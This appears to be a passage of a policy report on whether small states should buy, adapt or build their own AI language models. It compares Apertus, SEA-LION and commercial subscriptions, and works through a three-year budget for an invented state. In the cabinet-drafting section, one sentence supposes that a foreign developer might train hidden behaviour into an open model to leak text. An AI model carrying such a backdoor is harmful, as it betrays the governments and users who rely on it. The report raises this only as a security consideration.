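Apertus is Swiss in its design and governance, but much of the technology used to train it is foreign. It was trained on Alps, an American-built supercomputer with 10,752 Nvidia chips, using an extended version of Nvidia's training software. When a fault in Nvidia's driver slowed training unpredictably, the team had to switch off the feature that caused it. The team could only work around another memory problem until a new driver arrived.

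Version 1.5 of Apertus added technology from two Chinese models. The software that turns images into tokens comes from Emu3.5, a model from a Beijing research institute, and the team used Alibaba's Qwen to turn written conversations into speech for training. Nobody can withdraw these models now that they are published, but Swiss engineers didn't train them and can't inspect them as fully as they can inspect Apertus.

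In Netzwoche's *Wie das CSCS und Apertus die KI-Zukunft der Schweiz sichern* (2026), CSCS's director, Thomas Schulthess, says he thinks digital sovereignty is possible but autonomy is not. Chips are the clearest example. If Switzerland could no longer buy them from American companies, Ticino could keep translating with the machines and weights it already has. The country could also keep training models on Alps for some years, but its chips would age while competitors bought newer ones.

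## When is it better to buy, adapt or build?

For most small states, it makes sense to buy access for everyday work and adapt an open model for work that has to stay secret. Pretraining a model is rarely worth the money unless a state has partners or already owns a supercomputer. Because the best choice varies by task, a government will usually end up with more than one model.

### A framework for the choice

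Lu and colleagues suggest that governments start with practical questions: what the model is for, whether people would choose it over the chatbots they already use, and who will keep it up to date. A government then compares its options from seven perspectives:

| Perspective | What a government should ask |
|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Who can change the model's rules or switch it off? |
| Privacy, safety and security | Where does the text go, and who can read it? |
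| Cost | What does it cost to start, to run and to leave? |
| Economic and regional development | Will the project create skilled work or regional influence? |
| Resources and sustainability | Does the country have the engineers, chips and electricity? |
| National context | Does the model know the country's languages, law and customs? |
| Changing costs and capabilities | Would the answer be different in two years? |

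The framework has no scores or weights. That is reasonable, because a court and a school need different things, but it means a ministry could use the framework to justify almost any decision. One way to avoid this is to decide which property the task requires, drop the options that lack it, and choose the cheapest of the rest.

The framework recommends that countries with little money or expertise start from an existing open model. This advice is more convincing because some of the framework's authors led or co-led the development of SEA-LION and Apertus. They have pretrained models themselves and might be expected to favour building.

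### Four tasks

| Task | What decides | First choice | When to choose differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public information assistant | Local knowledge | A bought model with retrieval | The available models handle the language badly |
| Classroom tutoring | Quality | A bought model with the schools' own instructions | The supplier won't accept limits on using pupils' data |
| Court translation | Quality | Whichever model passes the court's test in that language pair | The evidence may not leave the court |
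| Confidential cabinet drafting | Secrecy | An open model on the government's own machines | The text is already public |

A public information assistant gets most of its local knowledge from the official pages it retrieves. In Portugal, an adapted model with retrieval roughly matched the commercial assistant on gov.pt, and a small OpenAI model beat Apertus on Zurich's city pages. A ministry will therefore probably gain more from improving its pages than from training a model. Lu and colleagues cite New York City, which spent over $600,000 on its own legal chatbot and shut it down after it gave unreliable advice. They suggest a reliable commercial model with controlled retrieval may be safer.

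Quality matters most in tutoring because pupils can compare the school's AI tutor with the free chatbot on their phones. Pupils in Estonia did this, and many preferred ordinary ChatGPT. A domestic tutor that explained fractions slightly worse would struggle to keep them, even if its Estonian were excellent.

Because a mistranslation can decide a case, a court should test models on the kind of evidence it handles, one language pair at a time. An adapted model running on the court's machines might pass the test for German to Italian, as in Ticino, but fail it for Tigrinya. If it fails and the documents are too sensitive to send abroad, the court needs a human translator.

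Cabinet papers need more protection because a government can't take back a leaked negotiating position. IMDA's *AI Playbook for Small States* recommends considering dedicated data centres for national security uses and cheaper cloud services for work that isn't sensitive. An open model run on disconnected machines keeps text as secret as a domestic model would. Even if its foreign developer had trained hidden behaviour into it, the model couldn't send the text out without a connection.

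The *Playbook* also describes how Finland's transport ministry piloted generative AI for drafting legislation in early 2024, using only Finnish models. The *Playbook* presents the choice as a gain in strategic autonomy. Secrecy can't have been the reason, because the test material was published EU law.

A government can arrange a fallback for each of these four cases, so continuity of service isn't the deciding factor in any of them. It would be for an emergency phone line, where even an hour without the model could matter.

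### A three-year budget

Suppose an invented state of 1.3 million people, about the size of Estonia, wants an AI assistant for all of its 20,000 office staff. It can buy subscriptions, adapt a 70B model or pretrain one of the same size. The comparison depends on these assumptions:

- A subscription costs $20 per person per month, the list price of ChatGPT Plus. That is a consumer product, so a government plan could cost more or less.
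- Chips cost $2 an hour. Lu and colleagues' table of training costs implies this rate, since the American open model Olmo 3.1 took about 1.376 million GPU-hours and cost about $2.75 million.
- One adaptation takes 76,160 GPU-hours, like the continued pretraining of SEA-LION's 70B version, and pretraining from scratch takes 6 million, like the main run of Apertus.
- Experiments double the computing. Lu and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times as much computing as the final run.
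- The state adapts a model twice in three years, to keep up with better base models, but pretrains only once.
- At busy times, 400 staff use the model at once. Four machines like the one in the Portuguese test, with 40 chips in total, run day and night.
- Each specialist costs $120,000 a year with overheads. The state needs three people to manage subscriptions, 15 to adapt and run a model, or 50 to build and run one.
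- Text, test questions and security checks cost $1 million for the adapted model and $3 million for the built one. With subscriptions, the three specialists do the testing.

The team sizes, salaries, number of users at busy times and costs of text are guesses, and a real government should replace them with its own figures. The main calculations are:

licences: 20,000 × $20 × 36 months = $14.4 million

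two adaptations: 2 × 76,160 × 2 × $2 ≈ $0.6 million

pretraining: 6 million × 2 × $2 = $24 million

running the model: 40 × $2 × 24 × 365 × 3 ≈ $2.1 million

| Three-year cost, in millions of dollars | Subscriptions | Adapted 70B model | Model built from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | 14.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Training | 0 | 0.6 | 24.0 |
| Running the model | Included | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Specialists | 1.1 | 5.4 | 18.0 |
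| Text and testing | 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| **Total** | **15.5** | **9.1** | **47.1** |
| Per resident, in dollars | 12 | 7 | 36 |

Adapting comes out cheapest, but its cost advantage over subscriptions depends on how many people use the assistant. Most of the cost of adapting is fixed, while the licence bill grows with every user. If running costs fall in proportion to use, subscriptions are cheaper below about 9,600 users. In Estonia, only 29% of invited pupils used the schools' app in a given month. If the same share of office staff used the assistant, and the state bought licences only for them, subscriptions would cost $5.3 million and adapting $7.6 million.

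The choice also depends on price and team size. With all 20,000 staff using the assistant, subscriptions would become cheaper than an adapted model if they were discounted to below about $11 a month, or if the adapted model needed 33 specialists instead of 15.

Buying by the token through an API could be cheaper still. Suppose each of the 20,000 staff asks ten questions a day on 220 days a year, each question uses 5,000 tokens, and tokens cost an average of $4 per million. The tokens would cost $2.6 million over three years, and six specialists to build and run the software around the model would add about $2.2 million. Adapting would become cheaper only if staff used about nine times as many tokens, which is possible if they have agents working through long files.

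Building remains the most expensive option under most reasonable assumptions. Even if somebody donated all the computing for training, it would cost about $23 million. With donated computing and a team of only 20, it would cost $12.3 million, which is less than the subscriptions but more than adapting. The table also understates the cost of building by treating the model as ready on the first day. If the work took 18 months and staff used subscriptions in the meantime, licences would add $7.2 million, less a small saving on running costs.

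The three assistants wouldn't be equally good. The subscription would probably include a stronger model and regular upgrades, so a state might reasonably pay more for it. A smaller adapted model might be better value than the 70B one. AI Singapore cut SEA-LION from 70 billion weights to 27 billion in version 4 after users in the region said that large models cost too much to run.

### Will a local model fall behind?

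The Tony Blair Institute, a London-based organisation that advises governments, worries most about states missing out on the best models. In its paper *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) argue that a country that can't use the most capable AI will come to depend on those that can. They think most states can't realistically train such models, since only 32 countries even host data centres built for AI. They would rather governments secure access to the leading models and focus on using them.

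Rapid progress in AI weakens the case for building a model. Lu and colleagues observe that the big suppliers often replace or retire a model within months to about a year. A government that spends two years building its own could launch one that its staff already consider obsolete.

Not every task needs the newest model. A model that translates routine letters well enough this year will still do so next year, even if a better one exists. A state can also redo its adaptation on a newer base model. Each adaptation is budgeted at only about $0.3 million in computing, although staff have to repeat their tests. And the newest models are the ones a small state is most likely to lose access to, as the June 2026 directive showed.

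The institute has received large donations from the foundation of Larry Ellison, who co-founded the cloud company Oracle, and advice to secure foreign computing suits companies like Oracle. In the report, however, Song and colleagues also recommend smaller models adapted to national needs and a domestic fallback for critical services. They distinguish between negotiating what a supplier provides and passively accepting a system that nobody in the country can modify or check.

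### The middle position

Several research institutes recommend a middle course between buying everything and building everything. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) call this "managed interdependence" in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, a joint report by the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies. They want governments to map what they depend on, from chips to applications, spread their risks among suppliers and insist on being able to move their data and software. They warn that sovereign projects can leave a country with expensive systems that hardly anyone uses.

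The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) gives similar advice. The advice is sensible but too general to help a ministry decide, for example, which model to buy for its tax office.

Meinhardt and colleagues at Stanford favour open-source AI as a way to widen a country's choices without losing access to the strongest models. Co-author James Landay says in Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026) that governments can easily get locked in to American companies. He compares changing the provider behind a country's whole AI infrastructure to changing cable companies, but says it is much harder. Chatham House also prefers open models, though it is writing about middle powers rather than small states.

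Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings, and the Stanford institute has received money from several of the companies whose products it examined. These donors benefit more from advice to stay interdependent than from advice to replace them. But open models and portable data make it easier for a government to leave a supplier.

The main argument for adapting a model is that it costs much less than building one. SEA-LION's 70B model used little more than 1% of the computing that Apertus did. In the three-year budget, however, adapting costs about 19% as much as building, because most of the money goes to staff. A finance minister who hears only the 1% figure may budget for plenty of chips but too few engineers.

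### What the extra money for building buys

Building a model would cost the invented state $38 million more than adapting one. The extra money would give it control over the training text and the tokenizer, and knowledge of what the model had learned from. Building wouldn't add secrecy or protection from a cutoff, since a state can run an adapted model on the same machines, and it probably wouldn't produce better answers.

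People who favour building argue that a model frames a country's history and identity for its citizens, so the country should control that framing. Lu and colleagues list this control among the benefits of owning a model. They also say the Apertus team aimed to show that developers can respect data owners' rights and still make a useful model. The team couldn't have shown this by adapting someone else's model.

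A government that wants its assistant to reflect its own norms can control much of what the assistant tells people through instructions, fine-tuning and retrieval, which cost far less than pretraining a model. Pretraining gives deeper control, but most of a small state's training text would still have to come from other countries. An Icelandic model would learn much of its history of the Cod Wars, Iceland's fishing disputes with Britain, from British sources unless its developers corrected for this.

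Developing skills is a better reason to build. Lu and colleagues call the disadvantage of waiting "capability debt", because engineers learn to train models mainly by doing it, and a country that never starts will find it harder to catch up. A government with experienced engineers can also judge suppliers' claims better. But if a project depends on a few such people, losing its lead architect can delay it by months or even years.

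After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, Singapore wanted its own people to learn how to train language models, and they did so without building a full-size one. The first open Llama model's licence didn't allow commercial use, so AI Singapore pretrained two small models from scratch, with 3 billion and 7 billion weights. A 3B model needs about one twenty-third as much computing per token as a 70B model. When open models with better licences appeared, the team switched to adapting them. By then, the leading developers were training on far more text than Singapore could legally use.

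Lu and colleagues write that the launch of the Alps supercomputer triggered Switzerland's decision to build Apertus. The country had already paid for the machine and had two strong technical universities to use it. Building a model could be worthwhile for another state in that position, especially if its law requires public bodies to know what data a model was trained on. It makes less sense for a state that would have to buy the computer first.

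For everyone else, it is worth keeping the option open cheaply. Lu and colleagues recommend running small training pilots and national tests, and deciding in advance what would make a government reconsider. For example, the invented state could agree to review its choice if its licence price rose by a quarter or an open model passed its tests for the first time.

### Does sovereign AI waste poor countries' money?

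In *We Must Help Countries Resist the Sovereign Generative AI Trap* (2025), Wayan Vota, who writes about technology in developing countries, calls sovereign generative AI digital nationalism in the language of development. He cites reported costs of more than $100 million to train GPT-4 and an estimated $191 million in computing for Google's Gemini Ultra, and argues that most countries can't compete at that level. He estimates that perhaps 10% of uses, such as military ones, need sovereign control, and that global models are better for the other 90%, including health care and farming.

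The 10% is his guess. He also cites Intelehealth, which he calls "our" telemedicine platform and says halved the time to diagnosis using global models adapted to local conditions. He therefore has both a stake in this approach and practical experience of it.

His criticism is largely right about pretraining. In a country where a teacher costs $5,000 a year, the $38 million difference between building and adapting would pay about 2,500 teachers for three years. It would be hard to justify spending that on a model that might answer pupils' questions worse than a free chatbot. Lu and colleagues also think that countries whose economies will keep relying on farming or mining may reasonably choose to use AI rather than build it.

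The comparison with GPT-4 is less fair, because Apertus and SEA-LION never needed to match the strongest commercial models. Vota himself recommends adapting open models to local languages. If commercial models handle a poor country's language so badly that its citizens can't use the service, the country may have good reason to spend a few hundred thousand dollars on computing. It should first check whether a newer commercial model has solved the problem, because the rapid gains in Dzongkha suggest that one might have.

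### Sharing a model

Small states could also share the cost. In the *Playbook*, Estonia's economy ministry recommends working with other countries and making the results open-source and reusable across borders. In Yew and colleagues' interpretation, the *Playbook* redefines sovereignty for small states as something they gain by pooling demand and talent in coalitions. Singapore convened the group behind the *Playbook* and funds its own regional model, so it stands to gain influence if its neighbours adopt the idea.

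Suppose four states like the invented one share a model, with 80,000 office staff between them. If training, specialists and text cost the same as before and only the running costs grow, each state pays:

| Three-year cost per state, in millions of dollars | Alone | Shared by four |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| Adapted 70B model | 9.1 | 3.9 |
| Model built from scratch | 47.1 | 13.4 |

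Sharing makes building slightly cheaper than subscriptions at list price. But it also lowers the cost of adapting, which is still less than a third of the cost of building. The table assumes that the four states need the same model. That might be nearly true of the English-speaking Caribbean, but Iceland, Malta, Estonia and Fiji would each need their own text, testers and fine-tuning. The table also leaves out any discount that states might get by buying subscriptions together.

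Mohamed Shareef, the former Maldivian technology minister, thinks the solution for small island states is "regional, not national". In *The Amplified Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), he reviews 14 island states' strategies and consults practitioners in the Maldives, Tonga and Papua New Guinea. He notes that hosting a system across the 1,190 islands of the Maldives is possible in theory but costly and fragile, and he also mentions the cost of electricity from diesel. Data centres could be shared as well. Uttamchandani, a World Bank official, told Fortune (2025) that not every country will warrant its own.

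Sharing a model is politically difficult because the countries involved have to agree on who pays, who decides on updates and what happens when one of them leaves. If one country provides most of the money and engineers, the others come to depend on a neighbour instead of on companies in California. SEA-LION has partly avoided this by involving partners in Thailand and Indonesia in data collection and training, which has led to local versions. Countries may also need separate versions for political reasons. Thailand and Cambodia, neither of them a small state, fought over their border in 2025, and no single account of that border would satisfy both governments.

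States can share some of the work without sharing a model. Shareef, who now advises a consultancy in the Maldives, wants regional bodies such as the Caribbean Community and the Pacific Islands Forum to pool technical staff and bargain with suppliers together. He wants suppliers to give at least 30 days' notice before changing a model used in public services, but admits that this will be hard to get until small states have more market power. A group of ten countries would have a better chance than the Maldives alone. Their regulators, with a few technical staff each, could also divide up the testing without having to agree on how a model should describe each country's history.
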